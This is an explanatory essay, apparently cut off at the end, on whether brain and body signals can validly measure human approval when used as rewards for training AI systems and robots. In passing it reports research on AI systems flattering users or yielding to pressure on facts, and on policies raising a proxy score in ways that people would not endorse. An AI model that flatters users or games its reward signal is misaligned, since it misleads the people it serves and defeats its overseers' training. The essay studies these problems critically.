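# Measurement validity when physiological signals stand in for human approval

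## How a bodily signal becomes a reward

Some researchers train AI systems and robots on signals from a person's brain or body instead of the person's stated judgement. A sensor records the person while the system works, software converts the recording into a score, and training adjusts the system to raise the score. The signals include mental workload read from the brain's electrical activity, the brain's response to a perceived error, and emotion inferred from the face, heart or skin. The score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for approval, which here means the person's judgement, given what the person knows, that what the system did was right or wanted. Training on the score helps only to the extent that the score tracks approval.

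### Reinforcement learning and human feedback

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random. After many rounds its policy becomes something like "on below 70, otherwise off", because that rule has earned more reward.

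Nobody can write a formula that scores a helpful answer or a considerate movement the way a thermometer reading scores a thermostat, so training from human feedback uses people's judgements instead. In the standard version for language models, which Lambert sets out in three steps, developers first train a model to follow users' questions. People then compare its answers, and their choices train a reward model, a learned function that scores new answers roughly as the raters would have. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's policy so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. Developers need the reward model because training produces far more answers than people could rate. The policy therefore trains against a proxy, a function fitted to the raters' choices, even before anyone introduces a brain signal.

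### What EEG and fNIRS record

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. A single neuron's signal is far too weak to detect there. According to the review *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation*, a signal reaches the scalp when tens of thousands of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are parallel and active in sync, so that their voltages add up. The equipment amplifies the voltage difference between each electrode and a reference electrode. Analysts often split the resulting trace into frequency bands, such as theta (4 to 7 cycles per second) and alpha (8 to 14), and study the strength of each.

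EEG tracks events to the millisecond but locates them only to within 10 to 20 millimetres, according to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*, and it picks up mainly the surface of the cortex. The electrodes also pick up eye movements, muscle tension and mains electricity, according to *Neural Correlates of Burnout Syndrome Based on Electroencephalography (EEG)*, so the signal from a blink or a clenched jaw is mixed with cortical activity in the recording.

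An event-related potential is the part of the EEG that follows a particular event, such as a flash or a sound, at a roughly constant delay. It measures between 1 and 20 microvolts, and background activity tends to hide it in any single recording. Researchers recover it by repeating the event many times, aligning the recordings to the event, and averaging them. Activity that varies between repetitions cancels out, and the response to the event remains. *Brain responses vary in duration* gives the classic case, in which a person watches for a rare target among frequent distractors, and the averaged responses to targets and distractors differ at about 350 milliseconds.

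An error-related potential (ErrP) is a brain response that follows within about half a second when a person makes, sees or is told of an error. A laboratory studying ErrPs can average over hundreds of trials, but a robot that learns from a person as it moves gets only one recording of the person's response to each movement.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) tracks blood oxygen rather than voltage. *Exploring Imagined Movement for Brain–Computer Interface Control* describes how an active patch of cortex first uses a little extra oxygen and then receives a rush of fresh blood. A source in a cap shines near-infrared light into the scalp, and detectors a few centimetres away measure the light that returns. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood absorb the light differently, so changes in the returning light reveal changes in oxygen. The blood response takes several seconds. *Towards the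 use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* calls it an "indirect proxy" for neural activity, and it does not show what that activity means.

### From act to reward

Suppose a person in an EEG cap watches a robot arm carry a red can across a cluttered table. The shortest route passes close to a green bottle, and the person would prefer the arm to stay farther from it. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) presents a training method designed for scenes like this one. Six steps lead from the arm's movement to a change in its policy, and each can fail even when the others work.

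1. *Action.* The policy moves the arm, here along the short route past the bottle. The reward will be misleading if the movement that the person watches differs from the movement that training goes on to score.
2. *Perception.* The person sees the arm pass the bottle. If the gripper blocks the view, or the person is looking at the can, the near miss goes unnoticed and no later link can recover it.
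3. *Mental state.* The person judges that the arm came too close. The same movement might instead produce surprise, or amusement, or nothing much.
4. *Signal.* The mental state changes something a sensor can pick up, such as the voltage at the scalp. Some judgements may leave no trace large enough to record, while a blink leaves a large one.
5. *Decoding.* A decoder, which is a classifier or regressor trained on earlier recordings, turns the signal into a number. Kim and colleagues' decoder estimates *p*, the probability that a stretch of EEG contains an ErrP, and the reward is *r* = 1 − *p*. If the decoder puts the probability at 0.8, the arm earns 0.2. A decoder trained on other people's brains may misread this one.
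6. *Training.* The learning algorithm changes the policy so that later movements earn more. It has to credit each number to the movement that caused it, which is harder with a signal like fNIRS that lags by seconds.

Under the formula *r* = 1 − *p*, the arm receives close to the full reward whenever the decoder finds no error response. That happens when the person is content with the movement, but it would also happen if the person had stopped watching. Kim and colleagues add rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions, so their arm does not learn from the EEG alone.

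The example of the person at the table also describes the intended use, not the experiment that Kim and colleagues ran. They simulated the arm and replayed EEG recorded earlier from twelve people who were watching robot errors in a real setting. No participant saw the arm that the reward was training, so the experiment tests the later steps of the process but not the step from the arm's action to a person's perception of it.

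It is important to distinguish the links because fixing one does not fix another. Better electrodes improve the signal, and more recordings improve the decoder, but neither helps if the person felt surprise and the designer wanted to measure disapproval. The usual figure for decoder accuracy can hide this mismatch. In the dataset that Kim and colleagues used, each recording is labelled by whether the robot made an error in that trial, not by whether the participant reported minding. A decoder that matches those labels has learned to tell error trials from the rest.

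### The case for implicit signals

Researchers distinguish explicit feedback, such as a rating or a button press, from implicit feedback, which a person gives off without trying to communicate. The first argument for implicit feedback is that explicit feedback is burdensome. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference judgement in 2026 at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025), which proposes fNIRS as a substitute, argues that explicit methods also often require active, focused participation, or an expert's demonstration when the task is complex. For someone working beside a robot, the interruption may matter more than the money. Stopping to press a button breaks the flow of the work, and Kim and colleagues add that it gives the user a second mental task.

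A bodily signal avoids many of the problems with explicit feedback. The decoder can produce a number for every moment of a movement, where a person might give one verdict at the end, and a policy learns faster when the feedback shows which part of the movement went wrong. Error-related potentials (ErrPs) arise involuntarily, so the person need not decide to respond. Some people can hardly give explicit feedback. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for users with impaired speech or movement, which uses an EEG "satisfaction" score to decide whether an image generator should try again.

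The argument from cost has weakened because human raters are no longer the only alternative. By Lambert's figures, a preference judgement from a strong language model costs less than a cent, and no method that requires a person to wear a sensor cap will match that. The remaining argument is that the body supplies information that neither a rater's button press nor a language model can.

ErrPs are involuntary, which both supports and complicates that claim. A person cannot inflate an ErrP out of politeness, but also cannot withhold it, qualify it or take it back on reflection, whereas a considered rating is a judgement the rater has chosen to give. Lambert similarly warns that developers may adopt simpler implicit data, such as how long someone views a page or whether they close a tab, without examining how these measurements interact with the setting that produced them once a model is trained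 on them and deployed again.

### Reinforcement learning from human brain

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, January 2026), a theoretical paper, is the clearest statement of the hope that brain recordings can provide information that ratings don't. It proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", in which people would rate a language model's outputs as they do now while a scanner or an EEG cap recorded their brain activity. Donoso argues that a rating is a voluntary action and that voluntary actions originate in brain activity, so this activity must contain whatever the rating contains. It probably also contains a good deal more, such as how sure the rater was or how hard the decision felt. Donoso hypothesizes that recordings can capture some of this extra information, even though they only approximate the activity itself.

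Signals of reward or value would count as additional reward, alongside the score from ordinary ratings. Markers of negative emotion would penalize some outputs. Signs of confidence would determine how much weight a rating carries, and signs of novelty or salience would direct the raters' attention to unexpected outputs. Donoso would also consider eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity as evidence of states such as stress, surprise or mental effort.

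The proposal includes a formula for the simplest case, in which one brain signal acts as extra reward. For an input *x* and an output *y*, training would maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) + α *B*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)]

Here *r* is the reward model's score and *B* is a number derived from a brain signal related to valuation. The last term, standard in training from human feedback, penalises the policy π for moving far from a reference policy π_ref, usually its own starting point, and β sets how heavily. The new element is α, the weight on the brain signal relative to the reward model's score. At α = 0 the brain signal has no effect. At α = 0.5, ignoring the last term, an output that raises *B* by two points can lose almost a full point on *r* and still earn a higher total reward.

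Training generates outputs that no person has seen, so Donoso allows *B*, the brain signal, to be predicted by a second learned model instead of recorded live. This adds another source of error, since the policy would then be raising a predicted brain signal, and even a recorded signal is only evidence of what the person values.

Donoso expects an EEG cap to add little to the cost of a rating session, but EEG has poor access to the ventral striatum, which lies beneath the cortex and is one of the regions from which the proposal would take its value signals. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and oxygen throughout the brain, can reach it, but the scanner is expensive and the rater has to lie still inside it.

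Donoso acknowledges that brain recordings are noisy and differ from person to person, and that inferring a mental process from activity in a particular region is not straightforward. The paper reports no experiment. In a shorter article from April in *Human brain data*, Donoso (2026) states that developers of large general-purpose models do not yet train them this way, and points to smaller successes, including robots that learned from EEG error signals.

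The formula depends mainly on Donoso's assumption that suitable processing will turn the recording into a meaningful number, and the formula then treats a higher number as better. For a system meant to do what people want, the number has to measure approval, rising when people judge that the system did right and staying the same when only something else about them or their surroundings has changed. It also has to keep measuring approval after a policy has trained against it, since the policy may find ways to raise the number that the person watching would not endorse.

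## What approval is, and what is easily mistaken for it

Approval is a judgement about a system's conduct. It depends on what the person knows and the standard they apply, and a change in either can reverse it even if the conduct stays the same. Someone who disapproves when the robot arm passes close to the green bottle may stop minding after learning that the bottle is empty. Someone in a hurry may prefer the short route even when the bottle is full.

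People may judge a model's responses by a standard that most developers would reject. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined logs of conversations with language models and found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. Reading examples, they saw that users tended to praise a model for going along with inappropriate requests, and that some used praise to encourage a model to perform harmful tasks. Praise for going along is real approval by the user's standard, but praise meant to coax a model into the next harmful step may not express a judgement at all.

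### Neighbouring states

Several other states often accompany approval, and each can also occur without it.

| State | The state without approval | Approval without the state |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, or pleasure in the moment | A person laughs when a robot drops the can | A patient endorses a dentist's drilling |
| Comfort | A care robot lets a patient skip painful exercises that the patient wanted to finish | The robot takes the patient through them |
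| Lack of surprise | A printer jams, as it does every morning | A navigation system takes an unfamiliar road and avoids a traffic jam |
| Low effort | An assistant fills in a tax form wrongly without asking anything | A tutoring program makes a pupil work out a proof |
| Arousal, or bodily activation | A car brakes late and nearly hits a cyclist | A thermostat keeps the room at 70°F |
| Satisfaction with oneself | A chatbot praises a weak essay and the writer feels talented | An editing program finds the essay's main mistake |

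Ease alone can attract people to a system. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people held short conversations with three AI systems, one sycophantic (flattering and agreeable), one neutral and one challenging. They then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. These people were especially likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging system to say their choice was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

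### Pleasure, desire and choice

Economists usually infer how much people value an outcome from their choices. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call value inferred this way decision utility and distinguish it from experienced utility, which is how pleasant or painful the outcome is. Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. The patient gasps and pulls back at each shock but forgets it by the next morning, so the patient's choices show no preference between the toasters even though the experiences of using them are very different.

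Kahneman and colleagues call the pleasure or distress of a single moment "instant utility", and they allow it to be measured by physiology as well as immediate reports. A bodily sensor could more plausibly capture this than any other part of their scheme. But they apply it only after a separate value judgement that pleasure is the relevant criterion, and approval is a value judgement of that kind.

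Desire and pleasure can also occur separately. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) distinguishes liking from "wanting", a motivational pull that depends on the brain chemical dopamine. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never voluntarily ate or pursued any other reward, but they still made the normal facial expressions of pleasure when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Addiction can produce the opposite imbalance, in which a person intensely "wants" a drug but no longer expects to like it much, disapproves of taking it, and sincerely wishes to quit.

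*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge and Robinson reserve the word wanting, without quotation marks, for ordinary desire with a goal that the person can state. Approval involves wanting only in this ordinary sense. Donoso proposes taking a value signal from the ventral striatum, but that region includes a main target of the dopamine system that underlies "wanting", so the signal might rise with craving as well as with approval.

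### Momentary, considered and informed approval

Momentary approval is a person's immediate verdict, and considered approval is their verdict after time to think. Whether approval is informed is a separate matter, since a person can think for a week and still rely on a false belief.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of any one kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent personal messages drafted by the assistant regretted it soon after, when they saw the result, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had acted on conspiracy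 theories that the assistant had endorsed went on believing them and never got the facts that might have changed their minds.

AI researchers have used both momentary and considered approval as training targets. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which uses momentary approval. A trainer watches the system and gives positive or negative feedback through a button, a spoken word or any other signal that software can convert into a number. TAMER learns a function *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) that predicts the feedback *h* for taking action *a* in state *s*. After each piece of feedback, it corrects the function using the error *h* − *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*), then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

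Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up expected rewards far into the future, but TAMER considers only the immediate feedback. Knox and Stone justify this by assuming that an attentive trainer has already weighed the action's long-term effects. This assumption is plausible for a button press that follows a few seconds' thought, but much less so for an error-related potential, which appears within about half a second.

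TAMER also treats silence more cautiously than the EEG reward *r* = 1 − *p*, which is close to its maximum when the decoder finds no error response. TAMER learns nothing when *h* is zero, because the trainer may have stopped watching. Knox and Stone also expect trainers to raise their standards as the system improves, though they did not test this. If they are right, an action that was praised in the first session could get no response by the tenth.

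Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed considered approval as the target. In the Arbital essay *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a person called Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not actually have to rate anything, so the imagined Hugh can have hours to think, many assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. A later Arbital essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, describes the target more briefly as how good the operator would consider an action "upon reflection".

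Very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities, so Christiano prefers something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. Extra information can also lead Hugh to reward recklessness. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur will drive across, because doing so has a 99% chance of the top rating. Christiano suggests that Hugh judge the decision by what Arthur knew, and also rate a collapse far below an unnecessary detour. Approval of a decision can therefore differ from approval of its outcome, even when the judge has all the facts.

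### Five hard cases

A colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible instrument, is often painful. An informed patient would usually judge that the doctor was right to perform it, even though the patient's face and heart rate would show distress. Judgments made after the pain has passed can also be unreliable. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial of 682 patients in which doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them, without telling them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many it hurt less than the moments before, and the patients who had it remembered the whole procedure more favourably. A system trained on patients' memories could therefore learn to prolong the examination.

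A brilliant chess move can look like a blunder, so a weaker player watching the game might disapprove at first and approve ten moves later. The player's immediate reaction would probably show surprise, which a decoder might classify as a response to an error. Christiano uses chess to show a limit of approval itself. An approval-directed agent plays the moves that Hugh, its human overseer, would think are good, whereas the best agent would play the moves that are good. Giving Hugh longer to analyse the position narrows the difference.

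Someone who asks for a pharmacy's opening hours will approve of a correct answer but have almost no bodily reaction to it. The answer's score therefore depends on what the designer chose to reward. It would be high if the formula rewards the absence of an error response. If the formula rewards positive emotion, the score would be close to zero, and the same answer with a joke attached would score higher.

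A flattering wrong answer pleases a reader who does not know that it is wrong. The reader's approval, and the pleasure the body probably shows, would both mislead a designer who wants informed approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model several personas. When repeatedly pressed to accept a wrong answer, the model finished with 81.9% of its answers correct under the "objective" persona and 8.7% under the most sycophantic one. Yet people who discussed policy questions with the objective persona rated it less satisfying and less respectful than the most sycophantic one was rated, with respect scores of 3.66 and 4.47 out of 5. The study shows that a system that readily gives way on facts can still receive favourable ratings. It does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because accuracy and ratings came from different tasks and the personas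 may have differed in warmth as well as agreement.

If a contract summary leaves out a penalty clause and the reader never sees the original, the reader approves and remains calm, but would disapprove on learning of the omission. Better sensors cannot help, because the reader's brain never had the information.

### The criterion dilemma

A researcher who proposes a bodily signal as a measure of approval faces a dilemma in choosing what to check it against.

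1. A designer should train on a signal in place of approval only if there is evidence that the signal tracks approval.
2. Nobody can observe approval directly, so the evidence has to come from comparing the signal with another indicator, which psychologists call a criterion.
3. The obvious criterion is people's explicit ratings.
4. If ratings are the criterion, every disagreement counts as an error in the signal. The best possible result is perfect agreement, so the comparison cannot show that the signal is better than ratings.
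5. If ratings are too flawed to be the criterion, agreement with them is no evidence for the signal, and the signal has no criterion.

With either choice, researchers cannot show that the signal improves on ratings. Researchers can still use a signal as a convenient substitute for ratings, as Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) did with faces in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. The team had 561 museum visitors use key presses to train a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario while cameras filmed their faces. They then trained a decoder to predict the key presses from the faces, and in simulation an agent could learn from the predictions alone. This could be useful because trainers tend to press keys often at first and rarely later. But the team measured the decoder's accuracy by its agreement with the key presses, so this measure could not reveal a case where the face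 was the better guide. Trainers who were told that their expressions would count tended to exaggerate them, which made the key presses easier to predict but made the expressions more like deliberate ratings.

One reply is that some ratings are better than others. Researchers could record a quick rating and a bodily signal as a person watches a system act, then explain what the system did and what resulted, and ask for a considered judgement. Suppose that the quick ratings match the considered judgement on 80 of 100 actions, and that the signal picks out 12 of the other 20 with few false alarms. The signal would then provide information that the quick ratings missed. This method cannot show that a signal is better than considered judgement, and a slanted explanation would bias the judgement used as the standard. The signal also cannot reveal an error that the person did not notice at the time.

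People's later choices are a criterion that does not depend on what they say. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for saline. They said both were placebo but pressed the cocaine button more often. Their choices revealed unreported "wanting" rather than approval.

Faulty memory can also distort choices. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial. Another trial added 30 seconds, during which the water warmed by one degree. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one. People who compare the two as hypothetical options almost always choose the shorter, which suggests that a debriefing should present the alternatives side by side. A signal may predict which systems people return to, but researchers would have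 to rule out craving and faulty memory before counting that as evidence of approval.

The most promising reply is to stop looking for a single criterion. Kahneman and colleagues note that reports of pleasure correlate only imperfectly with physiological indicators and facial expressions, but argue that what these measures have in common can define the concept. For approval, researchers could set out several related predictions in advance. The signal should agree with considered judgement, fall when a person learns that a welcome action did harm, and stay the same when the room gets hotter. Flawed ratings could then still count as evidence, and a signal could prove better than ratings where the other evidence favoured it.

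Measures may agree because they share the wrong cause. A smile, a relaxed heartbeat and a high rating given quickly could all come from liking. The predictions therefore have to cover cases where liking and approval differ. A signal of approval should stay high during a painful treatment that the patient endorses, and it should fall when a flattered reader discovers the mistake.

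## What makes a measurement of a mental state valid

Psychologists developed methods for testing measures of things nobody can observe, such as anxiety and intelligence, long before anyone trained a robot on brain signals. These methods also apply to bodily signals of approval.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it under similar conditions gives similar results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a person watches the same forty recordings of a robot arm on two mornings, and an EEG score meant to capture approval is nearly the same for each recording both times. The score is reliable, but it may not be valid. It would be just as reliable if the person tensed their jaw at every fast movement and the score came from the jaw muscles.

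*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Agreement between two EEG sessions a day apart is therefore evidence of reliability, while agreement between EEG and a judgement given after a full explanation is evidence of validity.

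Low reliability limits how strongly a score can correlate with any other measure. If the errors in two measures are independent, their correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A score with a reliability of .25 therefore cannot correlate above .50 even with a perfect measure of approval.

### Construct validity

A construct is a psychological attribute, such as workload or approval, that researchers must infer from measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure responds to the construct and not to other things. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argue that researchers must investigate construct validity whenever no available criterion is fully adequate, as is the case with approval.

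Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to describe how well X predicts sweating. But a psychologist who concludes that X measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat when they fail. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and .55 with how much painful shocks disrupt the student's thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results fit the anxiety explanation much better than the ambition one.

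The argument works only because psychologists already have expectations about anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl call such expectations a nomological network, a system of laws, possibly rough and statistical, that connects the construct to observations and to other constructs. A network for approval might include the claim that approval falls when people learn of harm. People who accept different networks can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. If a signal predicts immediate verdicts but not later ones, it passes a test for someone who takes approval to mean momentary approval, but fails one for someone who takes it to mean considered approval.

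A measure can also end up better than the criterion researchers first used to check it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. But the thermometer proved more consistent. Samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands. Because of that regularity and that theory, people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. This is the most encouraging precedent for the hope that a brain signal could improve on ratings, but approval does not yet have a counterpart to either the regularity or the theory.

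### Reading a matrix of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske divide the evidence for validity into convergent validity, which means that different methods of measuring the same attribute agree, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different attributes do not agree too closely. To check both, a researcher measures several attributes by several methods and correlates every measure with every other. The resulting table is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

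In the invented example below, people watch several hundred robot movements. They rate their approval, workload and surprise after each one, and software computes an EEG score for each state. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities. The bold figures show how well the ratings and EEG scores agree about the same state.

| | Approval, rated | Workload, rated | Surprise, rated | Approval, EEG | Workload, EEG | Surprise, EEG |
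|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, rated | (.85) | | | | | |
| Workload, rated | −.30 | (.82) | | | | |
| Surprise, rated | −.25 | .20 | (.80) | | | |
| Approval, EEG | **.35** | −.25 | −.55 | (.78) | | |
| Workload, EEG | −.15 | **.50** | .20 | −.40 | (.84) | |
| Surprise, EEG | −.20 | .15 | **.60** | −.70 | .35 | (.81) |

The EEG approval score correlates .35 with rated approval and −.55 with rated surprise, so it is more closely related to ratings of a different state than to ratings of the state it is named after. Unreliability cannot explain the low .35, because the two approval measures are reliable enough that they could correlate as highly as .81. With several hundred movements, the .35 would still be statistically significant, and a paper could report it alone as evidence that EEG predicts approval.

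The two EEG scores for approval and surprise correlate at −.70, or about −.88 after correction for unreliability, so the approval score is nearly the surprise score with its sign reversed. Some of this overlap may be method variance, which comes from the measuring procedure and not from the attribute. A single blink, for example, could affect both EEG scores. The evidence for the workload scores is better, because the two measures of workload correlate at .50, which is higher than any other correlation involving either of them.

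A designer who had measured only approval would have seen just the .35. Campbell and Fiske found that published studies often reported a single figure like this, and that fuller matrices tended to show poor validity. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of one another's honesty, but only .13 with courtesy measured by a word-association test. The ratings seem to have reflected a general impression of each child more than any particular trait.

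Using the matrix does not require assuming that the ratings are correct. If the EEG and the ratings disagree about approval, the fault may lie with either measure or with the assumption that approval is a single thing. Adding other methods, such as a judgement after a debriefing, would help to identify the fault.

### Validity as causation

Even a matrix with high and low correlations where they are expected does not show why a score varies. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Suppose people tend to approve of movements that are easy to follow, and the ease of following them, not the approval, changes the EEG. A score based on the EEG would then correlate with approval without measuring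 it.

*Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) builds on this definition and suggests starting from the interventionist theory of causation. In this theory, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else that matters, would change the second. An experimenter could show two groups the same recording of the arm passing close to the green bottle, after telling one group that the bottle is empty and the other that it holds a colleague's medicine. The groups should differ in approval even though they see the same movement. If their EEG scores do not differ, the score is probably not measuring approval.

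If the scores differ, the experimenter still has to rule out suspense, because the second group has more to worry about. Another recording, in which the arm creeps slowly around the edge of the table, could help separate suspense from disapproval. The slow movement is not suspenseful, but people who know that the task is urgent would disapprove of it, so their scores should fall if the scores measure approval.

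The causal definition also limits which kind of approval a fast signal can measure. A judgement that someone reaches an hour later, after learning what the robot did, cannot cause a brain response half a second after the movement. The response could still predict the later judgement if both result from something the person noticed at the time, but it would not be a measure of considered approval.

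As Borsboom and colleagues state it, the definition sets no minimum size for the effect, so a score would technically be valid even if approval caused 1% of its variation and surprise caused 60%. Higgins and colleagues require the causal relationship to be sufficiently strong. They also distinguish the validity a procedure can have in principle from the validity of particular scores. An EEG decoder might work well in the laboratory where researchers tested it and still produce meaningless scores when an electrode comes loose.

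### Four relations between mind and body

A signal that responds strongly to approval may also respond to many other things. In 1990 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary introduced a classification that takes this into account. *Interpretation of Physiological Indicators of Motivation* (Richter and Slade, 2017) describes the version Cacioppo and colleagues later developed, which is based on how many psychological states affect the signal and whether the relationship holds in every context.

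| | In a particular context | In every context |
|---|---|---|
| Several states affect the signal | Outcome | Concomitant |
| Only one state affects the signal | Marker | Invariant |

Richter and Slade use the example of the corrugator, the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown. Its activity increases as a leg exercise gets harder, which makes it an outcome of effort. If it increased with effort in every kind of task, it would be a concomitant. Because it also changes with mood, it cannot be an invariant of effort, or a marker of effort in any setting where mood also varies.

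Only a marker or an invariant allows a direct inference from the signal to the state. To establish one, researchers must show that other states do not affect the signal, and Richter and Slade point out that this work is dull and hard to fund. Richter and Slade knew of no physiological measure that had met this standard for any state related to motivation. They illustrate the practical consequence with a car that slows down when the driver's body shows signs of distraction. If the signal is only an outcome or a concomitant, the car might also slow down because a passenger told a joke.

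Anyone who uses a signal as a reward is in effect assuming that it is an invariant. Kim and colleagues' formula, *r* = 1 − *p*, gives the same reward for the same brain response, whatever the robot did and wherever it did it. A marker would be enough if the robot stayed in the setting where researchers had tested the signal, but a learning robot keeps producing new behaviour, and people may react to it in new ways.

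In practice, a designer can use a signal that falls somewhat short of an invariant. A nuisance cause is anything other than approval that changes the signal. If the score is roughly *aA* + *bN*, where *A* is approval and *N* is a nuisance cause, then the difference in score between two actions is *a*Δ*A* + *b*Δ*N*. A hot room shifts the score equally for both actions, so Δ*N* is zero and the action the person approves of more still scores higher. Surprise is a more serious problem because it depends on what the robot does. The designer therefore needs to rule out, or correct for, the nuisance causes that the robot's actions can influence.

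### From signal back to state

Laboratory researchers usually start with a mental state and look for a signal. They might find that a person's brain tends to produce a certain response when the person disapproves. Someone using a decoder has to infer the disapproval from the response. This is reverse inference, and it can go badly wrong even when the laboratory finding is correct.

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change someone's mind. Let *D* stand for disapproval and *S* for the signal. The probability that both occur is P(*S*|*D*) P(*D*), the probability of disapproval times the probability of the signal when there is disapproval. It is also P(*D*|*S*) P(*S*). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(*S*) gives

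P(*D*|*S*) = P(*S*|*D*) P(*D*) / P(*S*)

The signal can occur with or without disapproval, so P(*S*) is the sum of P(*S*|*D*) P(*D*) and P(*S*|not *D*) P(not *D*).

Suppose the signal appears in 80% of cases when the person disapproves and 40% of cases when they do not. The table shows the results for 1,000 movements if the person disapproves of half of them, and if they disapprove of one in twenty.

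| | Person disapproves of 50% | Person disapproves of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Signals with disapproval | 400 | 40 |
| Signals without disapproval | 200 | 380 |
| Chance that a signal indicates disapproval | 67% | 9.5% |

The signal doubles the odds of disapproval in both columns, from 1:1 to 2:1 and from 1:19 to 2:19, but in the second column more than nine signals in ten are false alarms. As a robot improves, people find less to object to, and its odds move from the first column toward the second. A decoder that was accurate for a clumsy robot can therefore become unreliable for a skilled one, even if the brain and the electrodes behave as before.

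Training can tolerate some false alarms if they occur at random, because they average out over many repetitions and the movements that people dislike still receive less reward. They do not average out if they are concentrated on one kind of movement, such as sudden but harmless ones.

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, applied the same reasoning to published brain scans. Neuroscientists often associate Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe, with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). If language processing is initially as likely as not, activity in the region raises its probability to 69%. The odds increase by a factor of 2.3, which statisticians conventionally regard as weak evidence. For a smaller, more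 selective region, the factor was 4.5. Poldrack cautions that these figures are rough estimates because the database sorted experiments into very coarse categories.

Poldrack also describes a study in which parts of the striatum, a region involved in reward, responded more strongly in mother rats that were suckling pups than in rats that received cocaine. The researchers inferred that suckling was more rewarding. Donoso's proposal to take a value signal from the ventral striatum relies on the same kind of inference. In 2011 Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to *The New York Times* objecting to an article whose writer inferred love of iPhones from activity in the insular cortex. They pointed out that studies of decision-making more often link this region to negative emotions than to positive ones.

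Reverse inference is still useful when the signal is selective for a mental state or when other evidence already makes that state likely. A spike in an EEG error score is more likely to reflect a perceived error if the person also reaches for the stop button.

### Prediction without a theory

A defender of bodily signals could reply that none of this matters if the signal predicts well. The statistician David Hand distinguishes representational measurement, which tries to capture something real about the object, from operational measurement, which only has to be useful for prediction. A thorough operationalist defines the attribute as whatever the procedure measures, and so does not have to show that the score reflects anything else.

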